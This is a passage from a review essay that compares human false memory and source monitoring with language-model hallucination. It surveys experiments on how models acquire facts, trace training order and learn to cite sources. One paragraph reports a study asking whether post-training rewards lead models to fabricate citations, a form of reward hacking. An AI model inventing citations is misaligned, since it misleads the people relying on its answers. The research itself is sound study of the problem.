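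Ray Barman and colleagues found a related effect in similarity search. They simulated thirty days of forgetting and used the exponent of a power law to measure how steeply retrieval declined as facts aged. With only a built-in penalty for age, the exponent was 0.009, which means almost no forgetting. Adding 10,000 competing sentences raised it to 0.46, near the human value of about 0.5. They acknowledge that this figure comes from a tuned range of settings, but competition clearly caused most of the decline. Neither experiment shows whether facts stored in a chat model's weights interfere in the same way.

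### Telling supplied words from generated ones

A model that invents a birthplace, such as Truro, early in a conversation might later treat it as something the user said. Avoiding this error requires what psychologists call reality monitoring, the part of source monitoring that distinguishes what a person imagined from what came from outside.

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested six models from the Gemma and Llama families with word pairs from DRM lists. In half of the trials, the model received both words and had to copy the second. In the other half, it received only the first word and had to generate the second. The model then judged whether the second word was external (given to it) or internal (generated by it).

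When the question came straight after the pair, every model identified 100% of its own words, which was easy because it had just written them. Accuracy on supplied words ranged from 47.9% for the smallest model in one condition to 100% for others. Many of these errors began when the model miscopied the supplied word. In another condition, the smallest model failed to reproduce 63.2% of the words it had received, and once it had written a different word, it was unclear who had supplied it.

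In a second experiment, each model worked through a block of ten or twenty pairs before answering questions about where the words came from. Without feedback, accuracy dropped to 38% for self-generated words, compared with 76% for supplied words. Ranjan and colleagues relate this to a theory that people remember perceived events in richer sensory detail than imagined ones, and so identify perceived events more reliably after a delay.

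Their own analysis favours a simpler explanation. A model that usually answers "external" will score well on supplied words and badly on its own, even if it remembers neither. One Gemma model got every self-generated word wrong in 376 of 400 conversations. The two accuracy figures average about 57%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. For most models, d′ was close to zero, which means that they could barely tell the two kinds of word apart. Llama 3.3 70B was the main exception, with a d′ of 2.01 for the shorter block and 1.62 for the longer one.

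Feedback on each answer made the two accuracies nearly equal, at 56.5% for supplied words and 56.7% for the model's own. Average accuracy hardly changed, so on the whole feedback shifted the balance between the two answers without improving the judgement. The smallest model began to reverse the labels, calling supplied words internal and its own words external.

People doing similar word-pair tasks also tend to mistake imagined words for supplied ones, but Ranjan and colleagues note that people perform well above chance. The task may be harder for a model because its own replies contain the second word of every pair, including the supplied words it copied. To identify a word's source, the model has to check whether the word also appears in the user's message.

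Two earlier experiments show how much the position of the question can matter. Chauvet (2024), in *Memory GAPS*, gave Mistral-7B a list of 48 words and asked whether particular words were on it. When the list and the question were in the same prompt, the model accepted every studied word and no others. When the list came first and the questions followed as later turns of a chat, it accepted 46% of studied words, 47% of associated words, 50% of rhyming words and 41% of unrelated words. Association made almost no difference, so this isn't a false-memory effect. The model had lost track of the list altogether. When asked for the first word, the second and so on, it named words from a different list, in one session a series of fruits. People in the original version of the experiment recognised 71% of the studied words after a delay and accepted only 20% of the associated ones.

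De Langis and colleagues found no such decline in their six models over 168 turns, so the decline isn't a general feature of chat models. Chauvet's model may have been unusually weak, or the software may not have kept the whole conversation in the context window.

In a follow-up, *Memory Traces* (2024), Chauvet gave the same model words to remember and then cues to recall them. The model did almost as well as people when the cue was related in meaning to the word, but much worse when the cue rhymed with it. Many of its wrong answers were words that were strongly associated with the cue but not on the list. Chauvet suggests that associations from pretraining often override what the model has just read. The result comes from a single small model, but it resembles the DRM effect more than the indiscriminate yeses in his first experiment did.

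### Why a visible list says little about the weights

When a language model produces a token, a mechanism called attention lets it draw on every earlier token in the context window, weighting some more than others. A model with the DRM word list still in its window is therefore like a student who takes the test with the printed list on the desk.

The models' successes fit this explanation. In tests by De Langis and colleagues, models repeated strings of fifty digits almost perfectly, while people manage about seven. Cao and colleagues found that GPT-4 recognised words equally well wherever they appeared in a list, and that replacing "library" with a random string such as "s3mc01m" barely affected its accuracy, although people usually find meaningless material harder to remember. Arithmetic between study and test can occupy a person's mind while a memory fades, but it removes nothing from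 a context window, and it made no difference to the model's recognition of studied words. De Langis and colleagues call the comparison with people "inherently flawed in the case of memory".

Errors appear when the text becomes harder to search or use, for instance when 980 facts share the same few parts or when the question comes many turns after the word. These are failures to use available information if the text is still in the window, but it may not have been in every case. Ranjan and colleagues left the context window at their software's default length. If a conversation outgrew that length, the software would have dropped some of the text, and the model would have been answering questions about words no longer in its input.

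These experiments don't measure how well a model answers from parametric knowledge. A model could score perfectly on every DRM list in its context window and still hallucinate frequently, or it could track a conversation badly and still know many people's birthplaces. The rate at which a model accepts lures is therefore no evidence of how often it hallucinates.

The weights do affect these tests, since they determine how a model processes its context. Gemma 2 9B wrongly accepted a fifth of the lures even though those words were not on the lists, so associations from training must have influenced its answers. In-context DRM tests can show whether such associations override text in the context, but not what they do when there is no text to override. Cao and colleagues' largest fan experiment provides even less evidence about stored knowledge, because its facts consisted of made-up identifiers.

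The embedding study is the one exception, because its similarities come directly from trained weights. But an embedding model only measures similarity, so it neither answers questions nor declines to answer them. None of these groups tested parametric memory in a chat model, which would require training the model on the DRM lists and then asking about them in a new conversation, with only the question in the context window.

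## Training experiments: how facts enter the weights without an episode of learning

One proposed difference between false memory and hallucination is that a language model has no encoding episode to distort. Researchers can test this claim directly because they can choose which texts appear in training, when and how often, and measure the effect on the model after every step.

### What one training step does

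In each step of pretraining, the software computes the loss on a batch of texts. It works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. In its simplest form, the step is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · (1/B) Σ ∇L(xᵢ; θₜ)

where θₜ stands for the weights before the step, B for the number of texts in the batch, and ∇L for the list of slopes, one per weight. The learning rate η is a small number that sets the size of the move.

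Suppose a batch includes the obituary of the novelist from Leeds. In OLMo, a family of models with public training data, a batch has 2,048 texts, so the obituary contributes about one part in two thousand to the average. The step makes "Leeds" slightly more probable after her name. The model also uses the same weights for other predictions, so later steps partly undo the change. The usual update method also carries nine tenths of its running average of slopes into the next step, so the effect of one text builds up over several steps.

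In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the pretraining of OLMo models from saved versions and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or in paraphrase, and others appeared only once. After every step, the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the key words in test sentences about the passages.

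The probability jumped after each exposure and then sank until the next one. Chang, Park and colleagues call the jumps "micro-acquisitions". On their account, a fact enters the weights as the sum of these jumps, minus whatever the model forgets in between. They describe the forgetting by

ΔR ≈ −a · log(t₂ / t₁)

where R is the share of the gain that remains, t₁ and t₂ are two times since the last exposure, and a is the rate of loss. The model therefore loses as much of the gain between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000.

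If the entire gain from one mention of a fact disappears before the next mention, the model may never learn the fact, however long training lasts. Chang, Park and colleagues call the longest interval that still allows learning the learnability threshold. They estimated it by extending the fitted lines, and they warn that the true value may differ and probably varies between kinds of facts. Still, the threshold plausibly explains why a model doesn't learn a birthplace that appears in one short obituary.

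### What a single exposure leaves behind

The models also assigned higher probability to a passage's key words after training on it only once. The average gain per exposure was largest in this condition because the first exposure has the greatest effect.

An earlier study, Orhan's *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023), tested single exposures under much more favourable conditions. Orhan trained nineteen models, the largest with 13 billion weights, on 600 blog-post sentences they had never seen. He paired each sentence with a new one and counted the pair as correct if the model's loss was lower on the studied sentence. After a single exposure, nearly all the models scored very high, and all of them beat the accuracy Roger Shepard had found in people in a similar 1967 experiment. The models did well even when the new sentence differed by only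 one synonym, such as "duty" for "obligation".

Recall was harder than recognition. Orhan gave the models the first half of a sentence and let them complete it. After one exposure their recall was far from perfect, but after three most of them could complete ordinary sentences almost perfectly. When he continued training one of the better models on news text, recall dropped steeply within about ten updates and then declined slowly. The model could still recall some sentences after 100,000 updates, and recognition declined much less than recall. Orhan notes that human memory also tends to fade quickly at first and slowly afterwards.

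The comparison with Shepard's participants favors the models. The participants had to decide which sentence they had seen, whereas Orhan computed the losses and made the decision for the model. He also searched for the learning rates and batch sizes that gave the best memory. His results show what a few updates can do to the weights, but they don't measure the effect of one obituary in a batch of 2,048 texts.

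Together, the two studies weaken the claim that models have no encoding episodes. It would be more accurate to say that models have exposures but do not store them as episodes. Researchers can identify the training step at which an exposure happens, measure the change it makes and follow that change as it decays. But the model seems to lack a separate record of the exposure, because the step alters weights that every other text also alters. It is a further question whether those weights keep some trace of when the model was trained on a fact, such as the order of training.

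### Memorised sentences and usable facts

A model can also retain a text without being able to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote biographies that gave each one a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies, trained them further on questions and answers about half of the people, and then asked them about the other half.

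| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five with different wording, facts in the same order | 41% |
| Five with different wording and shuffled sentences | 96.6% |

The models in the first row had memorised the biographies almost perfectly. More repetition didn't help. Even a larger model that had read every biography 1,350 times could answer almost no questions about people outside the question set. The main exception was the birth date, which always came right after the name. A model in this condition gave it correctly for 33% of people.

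Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activations, to predict each fact at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one fixed biography per person, a probe could hardly predict the employer until the model had read everything up to the word before it. The model had tied the employer to the preceding sentences instead of to the name, much as people can sometimes recall a line of a song only by starting from the beginning. When the model had been trained on five varied biographies per person, probes could predict nearly all six facts as soon as it had read the name.

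A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the weights contain no trace of the right one. Suppose ten newspapers had printed the novelist's obituary word for word. A model might correctly complete the obituary's opening sentence with "Leeds" and still answer "Truro" when someone asks where she was born. One article about her in different words might help the model answer the question more than the ten copies.

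Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) tested more realistic texts in *FICTIONALQA*. They used GPT-4o to invent events and describe them in news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries, other styles and terse fact sheets. They then trained Llama and Gemma models on mixtures of 5% invented text and 95% ordinary web text. A person might find the fact sheets easiest to learn from, but they improved the models' answers to multiple-choice questions the least, even though the models came close to memorising them. The comparison isn't quite fair, because there were far fewer fact sheets than other documents and the models saw each one more often during training.

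The same experiments also show that learning a fact is hard to isolate. The models became more accurate on questions about events they had never read about, though they improved slightly less than on events in the training text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the models had partly learned what such invented events are generally like. This general knowledge is close to gist in fuzzy-trace theory, and it can make a made-up answer more plausible.

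### When a model starts to invent details

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used similar biographies to follow learning from the start, mostly in a model with 44 million weights. Learning had three phases. The model quickly learned general statistics, such as how common each birthplace is. Its performance then reached a plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The model began to learn which birthplace belonged to whom only after this plateau.

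During the plateau, the model was developing a way of looking up facts. To predict a birthplace, it has to attend to the person's name, and Zucchet and colleagues saw this attention increase. When they gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had passed the plateau, the plateau disappeared. They infer that a model retains little about individuals from texts it trains on before it can look up facts this way.

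Before the model had learned about any individuals, it spread its predictions for a new name according to how common each answer was, which is the best anyone could do without information about the person. When it began to learn about individuals, it also began to make confident, wrong predictions about people who had never appeared in its training data. It was less confident about these people than about those in the data, which matters for whether a model could learn to withhold an answer.

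Zucchet and colleagues then trained the model on biographies of new individuals. Within the first few hundred steps, its performance on the old individuals collapsed, while it had learned very little about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the old individuals helped the model recover but didn't prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns hardly changed, so the damage seems to have been to the stored facts themselves. New learning can disturb old memories in humans too, but here the new individuals had no connection with the old ones except that facts about both were stored in the same weights.

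### People who know facts without the episodes

In 1997, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampus, a structure needed for memory of events, had been damaged at birth or in childhood. They remembered little of their everyday lives, but they had attended ordinary schools, and their language, literacy and factual knowledge were in the low average to average range. If language models hallucinated because they lack episodes of learning, people with very poor episodic memory should have trouble learning facts, or at least telling what they know from what they don't.

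People can evidently learn a large store of facts with very little memory of learning them, so the absence of stored episodes is by itself a weak explanation of hallucination. However, the patients did have some memory of events, and their scores measured what they knew, not how often they would invent an answer when they didn't know one. A test of obscure facts with "I don't know" as an option would be more informative.

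Healthy people also lose the episode while keeping the fact. Martin Conway and colleagues, also in 1997, asked psychology students to say for each answer in a test whether they remembered learning it or just knew it. The best students in lecture courses mostly remembered at first, but mostly just knew when they took a test again months later. Much of an adult's general knowledge is probably like this, and in this respect it resembles a model's parametric knowledge. But the students had a memory of the lecture before it faded, and nothing suggests that a model ever has a separate memory of the obituary.

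In 1996, Daniel Schacter, Mieke Verfaellie and Leslie Pradere gave the DRM task to patients with amnesia, who recognised fewer of the studied words than healthy people did. Surprisingly, they also falsely recognised fewer of the critical lures. To believe that "sleep" was on the list, a person apparently has to retain at least the list's theme. Knowing that "sleep" goes with "bed" is not enough, since people with amnesia generally know that as well as anyone.

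Poor memory for an episode makes DRM false memories rarer. This is hard to reconcile with the view that models hallucinate because they lack episodes and that their hallucinations resemble DRM false memories. If models hallucinate often without storing episodes, either their hallucinations should be compared with errors of general knowledge, or the weights must retain something like the theme of a text after its details are lost. The second possibility is open. Researchers could train a model on DRM lists, continue training on other text until it can no longer recall the words, and then test whether it assigns the lures a higher probability than other unstudied words.

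### "I would remember learning that"

A reader who knows the novelist's work well might reject Truro as her birthplace with the thought, "If she had come from Cornwall, where both her books are set, I would remember reading that." The reader doesn't remember where she was born but can use that gap as evidence. To do so, the reader has to judge both that nothing comes to mind and that something would have if the claim were true.

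How strongly a missing memory suggests that a remark was never there depends on how likely the reader would be to remember it. Suppose the reader would remember such a remark in 95 cases out of 100. Finding no memory of it is then 20 times as likely if the remark was never there as if it was (1 against 0.05). If the reader would remember it only half the time, the ratio is 2 to 1, and the missing memory is weak evidence. The inference works well for striking claims and badly for dull ones, such as the birthday of a minor official.

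Robin Sloan's argument about the invented Ruby methods relies on this inference. A language model has weaker grounds for making it. In Orhan's experiments, recall could fade within tens of updates, so a model that can't produce a fact may well have read it. The model also has no obvious way to estimate how well it would have retained a given remark, whereas people can judge from a lifetime of remembering and forgetting.

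But to avoid naming a town, a model only needs to detect that it hasn't learned the birthplace, not whether the obituary was in its training data. The lower confidence that Zucchet and colleagues found for strangers suggests that the model may already contain a signal of this. An ordinary pretrained model hasn't been trained to respond to that signal with "I don't know".

### An account that needs no memory trace

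Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination without reference to episodes, sources or distorted traces. They start with a simpler task, which they call Is-It-Valid. A judge receives a mixture of statements, half of them true ones from the training distribution and half of them false ones chosen at random, and has to tell which are which. Any language model can serve as the judge: it accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above a certain threshold, which is 1 divided by the number of possible false statements. They prove that

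err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of false statements among those the model generates, and err_IIV is its error rate when classifying statements as valid or false. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements. δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their actual share of the training distribution.

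If the model has never seen a person's birthday, it has no basis for preferring any of the 365 dates. When it judges whether a given date is correct, it can therefore do no better than chance, and it errs half the time. Doubling that error rate gives 1, and subtracting |V| / |E| barely lowers it, because there are only two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know") against 364 wrong dates. A model with a small δ will therefore nearly always be wrong when it names a date for such a person.

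To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing. The share of observations in a sample that occurred exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be something new. A naturalist who has seen many species only once should expect more unseen ones. For birthdays, the corresponding figure is the singleton rate, sr, which is the share of training statements that give a birthday mentioned nowhere else. With N training statements, they prove that with at least 99% probability

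err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them give a birthday that appears nowhere else in the text, so the singleton rate is 0.20. Subtracting the second term (about 0.005) and the third (about 0.015) leaves 0.18, so the model must err on at least 18% of birthdays, minus any miscalibration. With only a million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term would be 0.118 and the minimum would fall below 8%.

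The number of birthdays that appeared once indicates how many others the model never saw, though the model may still get the ones that appeared once right. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can come close to the minimum error rate, at about sr × 364/365. A model that remembered every birthday it had read and guessed the rest at random would have this error rate, so hallucination doesn't require a faded or distorted trace. Real models also forget, which adds errors, and the novelist's birthplace may be one of them.

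The theorem assumes that the right answers follow no pattern. This is reasonable for birthdays but less so for birthplaces, where a Cornish setting is a real, if misleading, clue. The account therefore predicts how often a model will be wrong, but not that its answer will be "Truro" instead of "Aberdeen". Memory researchers try to predict which errors occur, so the two explanations compete less than they seem to.

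The theorem concerns calibrated models, but it is consistent with the overconfidence that Zucchet and colleagues found when they tested their model on people absent from the training distribution. The theorem requires calibration only on average over that distribution and at a single threshold.

Kalai and colleagues think hallucination is avoidable. For example, a program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. It is badly calibrated in their sense, because its output doesn't match the distribution of ordinary text.

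"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that benchmark scoring helps hallucination persist after post-training. Of the ten widely used benchmarks it examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. An answer then has a positive expected score only if its probability of being right is above 0.9, and a random guess at a birthday would lose almost nine points on average.

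### Replies to the statistical account

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects to the word "guessing" because it implies that the model could have withheld an answer, whereas a language model must always produce a next token. But a model can withhold an answer by producing the tokens "I don't know", and training can make that response more or less probable. The objection also doesn't affect the theorems, which are about probabilities, whatever the behaviour is called.

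Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the predicted relationship between hallucination and the share of facts seen only once in training. They built very simple models that generate each item based only on the one before it, and trained them on facts about films, such as the actor, director and year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. The theory predicts a rise. The hallucination rate rose more slowly than the share of facts seen once, which also fits the theory, because miscalibration rose too and the theory subtracts it from that share to get a lower bound on the hallucination rate. These models hallucinate by combining parts of true facts, for example a real film with the director of another.

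They then made the models miscalibrated on purpose by repeating some training examples. In these models and in language models fine-tuned on biographies, repeating as little as 5% of the examples cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. This supports the claim that there is a trade-off between calibration and avoiding hallucination. It also seems to conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li's advice to vary the wording, but they measured how often a model can answer a question, while this study measured how often it generates falsehoods. The published version lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which match two of the theory's authors. If they are the same people, they were well qualified to judge the mathematics but had an interest in the result.

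The claim about incentives is harder to test, because it concerns what post-training rewards. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) preregistered his predictions and asked twelve versions of open models 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in pretrained models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for sources raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models but not in the pretrained ones. Asking for a longer answer didn't have the same effect.

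However, his most specific prediction, that if rewards taught models to fabricate, the increase would be greatest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, failed. Naboulsi concludes that the reward explanation is possible but unproven, since a model that simply follows instructions will also supply more references when asked for them. To settle this, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changes. His labels also come from a single annotator, and he treats some of the rates as upper limits because the automated checker sometimes failed to find real works.

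The request changed how much the post-trained models invented even though their weights stayed the same, so the rate of hallucination depends on more than what a model has stored. People's memory errors also depend on more than what they have stored, which is why Roediger and McDermott told their students not to guess.

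## Experiments on whether models keep track of where and when they learned a fact

Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out the standard psychological account of how people identify a memory's source, the source monitoring framework, in 1993. As Chauvet summarises it, people typically evaluate what comes to mind and attribute it to a source while they are remembering, rather than retrieving a label that names the source. To tell a perceived event from an imagined one, for instance, they compare qualities such as sensory detail and context (*The Attribution Blind Spot*, 2026). People who object that a model keeps no record of its sources often assume, contrary to this account, that a person does. Sloan, for example, argued that what he knows stays tied to the moment he learned it.

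Someone who knows that a novelist was born in Leeds might remember a column of small print beside a photograph and infer that they read the fact in a newspaper. This inference can be wrong. A friend may have told them, and they may associate the fact with small print only because they have seen so many obituaries.

People mostly manage without source tags, so a fair experiment would test whether a model keeps any information from which it could work out a source, rather than whether it stores tags. This information could be a trace of when the model trained on a fact or of what kind of text the fact came from. The model must also be able to use the trace when it answers; it is not enough for a researcher to find it in the model's activations.

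### Document or own knowledge

Models can sometimes report whether an answer came from a document in the context window or from their weights. The wording of the answer often doesn't reveal its source. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that knowledge from the two sources takes largely distinct routes through a model, which suggests that the model's activations contain signals of which source it used.

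Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues tested what a model relies on when it reports its source (*Context or Knowledge*, 2026). They gave four models (7 to 32 billion parameters) a one-sentence document and a question. When the document was about the capital of France, a model answered "Paris" and named the document as its source. When the document was about snow, it gave the same answer but named its own knowledge as the source.

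The researchers then edited the temporary numerical states that the model had built up, after it had answered but before they asked about the source. Deleting or replacing the document's states never changed the source the model reported, so the model wasn't rereading the document. The researchers then replaced the states of the question and answer with those from a run with a different document. The question and answer had the same words in both runs, but the reported source now matched the other run every time. The report therefore depended on information left over from producing the answer, which is closer to source monitoring than to looking up a label.

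They kept only the runs in which the unedited model had given the expected answer and report, so these results don't measure how often models report their sources correctly. Ranjan and colleagues found that after a block of word pairs, most models could barely distinguish the words they had been given from their own. The trace also comes from the conversation, so a correct report of "my own knowledge" doesn't identify which training text the knowledge came from.

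### Traces of training order

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, looked for a trace that training itself leaves in a model. They took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random string such as "sjdhf", so that the model couldn't use what it had learned earlier about the person. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on one group after another, with five passes through each. The training data consisted of questions and answers about these people, such as when "sjdhf" was born.

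After this training, Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model a kind of question it had not seen during the training, such as what "sjdhf" means, and averaged its activations for each of the six groups. When projected onto a suitable plane, the averages lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training. The lines from four separate training runs were roughly parallel. The researchers suspect that the pretrained model already had this direction before this training.

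Averages can line up even when individual cases overlap heavily, so the researchers also trained probes on single names. A probe distinguished the first group from the last with over 90% accuracy on names it had not seen (guessing would give 50%). Neighbouring groups were harder to tell apart, especially the earliest ones.

The model could also use this information, at least after further training. The researchers fine-tuned a model on two groups in sequence, then trained it to answer which stage a name came from. It was right for 79.8% of the names they had left out of that extra training.

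The trace also persisted when the researchers trained the six-stage model for 30 more passes on all the groups mixed together, which did not reward keeping the groups apart. The probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, still above chance. The probes also remained about as accurate at most positions in the question when the researchers matched early and late names on measures of activation size and output confidence, which suggests that they were not merely detecting how confident the model was about recent names.

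It is less clear what the trace records. When the researchers trained the model on an old group again, it moved to the recent end of the line. A group that had fifteen passes instead of five also moved in that direction, so a group's position reflects both how much the model was trained on it and how recently. A person who dated memories only by their vividness would similarly mistake a story they had heard many times for a recent one.

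In another test, every name appeared in both stages, but with different questions in each. Probes correctly identified the stage in which the model had trained on a particular question only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed even this weak signal. This is closer to a test of memory for an encoding episode, since it concerns a specific text and not just a familiar name. The result fits the earlier training experiments, in which an exposure changed the weights but left no separate record.

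The models had at most 8 billion weights, the facts were simple and artificial, and all the training stages were fine-tuning. The 79.8% figure also doesn't show that a model would use the information without being trained to. Most importantly, the trace reflects when and how much the model was exposed to a fact, not where the fact came from. If one fact came from an encyclopedia and another from a gossip forum in the same stage, these results give no evidence that the model could distinguish their sources.

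Pretraining also leaves a trace of the order in which a model saw its training texts. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, studied Pythia and OLMo, two families of models whose training order is public. The models tended to give higher probability to texts from later in training. A sister model trained in a different order showed almost no such correlation. The correlation usually survived when others fine-tuned the models. In all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned versions, the probability of finding a correlation this strong by chance was at most about one in 100 million.

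This certainty comes from averaging over many texts. The probabilities of individual texts are noisy, and the researchers needed to know the training order to find the pattern. Developers also usually shuffle the texts, so the position of the novelist's obituary in training can't be used to identify it as an obituary. Order could be more informative when developers train in phases, if one phase contained mostly textbooks and another mostly conversations.

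### Sources that affect what a model learns

A source can influence learning even if the model can't name it later. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements that a made-up name stood for a famous person, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two random strings, which served as sources. Statements with the first string agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training text, while those with the second contradicted them.

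The researchers then trained the model on statements about new names, with no questions and answers to confirm or contradict them. The model later answered questions about these names slightly better if the statement had carried the reliable string, and this difference held over twenty repetitions. For names from the first stage, however, the researchers' probes could not recover which string had accompanied the statement. A source's reliability had affected how much the model learned from it, apparently without leaving a readable record of the source. Similarly, a person may believe a claim because a good newspaper printed it, then forget where they read it.

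However, the probes did find the record when the made-up name came before the string instead of after it. The experiments used toy data, and one result remains unexplained. On one test, the model did better with statements that carried a third, unfamiliar string than with those that carried the reliable one.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) later used real sources in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They put the web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each text for the first 90% of pretraining. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way matched the average score of one trained without the domains, while using a third less data. Starting the prompt with a domain also affected the trained model's answers. On a set of common-sense questions, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it began with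 that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

Gao and colleagues concluded from tests with scrambled addresses that the domains help mainly by grouping texts from the same source. Two later studies broadly agree. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that full web addresses speed up pretraining, while quality scores and topic labels do not. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that such labels do help if they are fine-grained enough.

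This training runs in one direction. Gao and colleagues computed the loss only on the text and not on the address, so the model learned to predict text from a source but never to predict the source from a text. One could try to reverse the prediction with Bayes' rule:

P(source | text) ∝ P(text | source) · P(source)

For example, a researcher could put different web addresses in front of the sentence "She was born in Leeds" and see which one makes the model assign it the highest probability. This would infer a source from the qualities of the text, much as the source monitoring framework describes. But it would only indicate which sites print sentences of that kind, not where the model learned this one.

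Models also respond to named sources in the context window. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that when texts conflict, models favour the source with the more credible reputation. However, their stated preferences among sources differ considerably from their behaviour, so a model's answer about which source it relies on is unreliable.

### Teaching a model to name its sources

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, trained a model to cite the documents it had learned from. They generated 100,000 short documents, each combining facts about two to four invented people, and each fact appeared in only one document. Every document had a code made from the first letters of the people's surnames. For example, the document containing the fact that Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams had the code "bro-goo-aus-joh".

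The researchers continued pretraining TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on these documents with the codes inserted. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the documents, with each answer ending in the right code. Finally, they tested it on questions about the other half, which had appeared with their codes in pretraining but not in fine-tuning.

In the best version, the model answered 88.8% of these questions correctly, and it put the right code first for 47.3% of the correct answers. It got both the answer and the citation right for about 42% of questions. The surnames in the codes might have made the task easier. With random eight-digit numbers instead, the model still cited the right document for 39.8% of its correct answers, so it had learned real links between facts and documents.

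The code's position strongly affected the results. A single code at the end of each document barely worked, probably because the model associated it with the whole document rather than with individual facts. Putting the code after every sentence worked, but it lengthened the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. An alternative that added less text was to leave one code at the end and train the model to write out the rest of the document before citing it.

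The method also needed several copies of each document with the sentences in different orders. Repeating the facts in other documents improved the answers but not the citations. Allen-Zhu and Li similarly found that whether a model could answer questions at all depended on varied copies.

The web is much messier than a set of invented documents that each contain unique facts. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried the approach on Wikipedia, ordinary web pages and scientific papers, as well as on invented documents, and used titles instead of codes. Appending the title to passages of each document hardly helped. Adding generated exercises worked much better. In some, the model practiced recalling facts from a document given its title, and in others it practiced giving the titles of documents that support a given answer. The exercises contained about seven times as much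 text as the original documents.

| Share of citations that were right | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | Invented documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, citation practice only | 20.0% | 5.9% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Same model, titles appended in pretraining | 24.1% | 8.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Same model, titles and exercises | 30.9% | 29.3% | 32.6% | 24.4% |
| GPT-4.1, shown three examples | 23.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |

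The Wikipedia column is misleading because the title of a Wikipedia article is usually the name of its subject, which a model can often guess from the question. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model from OpenAI, gave more correct answers than the Qwen models, but its citations were no better than this kind of guessing would allow. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4.1, since Huang and colleagues could restrict only the Qwen models to titles that exist.

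The researchers also checked whether the exercises had merely taught the model to guess titles better. In a separate test on invented documents, the model named the correct title about 40% of the time even when many other titles were closer in meaning to the answer. Repeating the documents more often raised the model's accuracy at naming a document it had in front of it from 27% to about 75%, but slightly lowered its accuracy at naming the source of its own answers, from 7.8% to 6.0%.

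A language model's weights can therefore hold usable links from facts to documents, but ordinary pretraining does little to create them. Even with the exercises, about two thirds of the citations were wrong by Huang and colleagues' measure, which may miss some cases where a different document also supports the answer.

### Tracing a fact from outside the model

Researchers can also look for the source of an answer without asking the model. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, call this fact tracing. One method they tested estimates the influence of a training text z on a statement q as

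influence(z, q) = Σ ∇L(q; θₖ) · ∇L(z; θₖ)

where the sum runs over the steps at which the model trained on z, and ∇L is again the list of slopes used in a training step. If the two lists point in similar directions, a step that made z more probable also made q more probable.

Some methods try to identify which training sentences taught a model a fact. To test them, Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned a model on sentences stating real facts it didn't know, so they knew in advance which sentences the methods should find. Two of these methods, including one based on similar activations, found the right sentences less reliably than a simple search for shared words, which doesn't use the model. The two methods did relatively better on made-up facts with varied wording.

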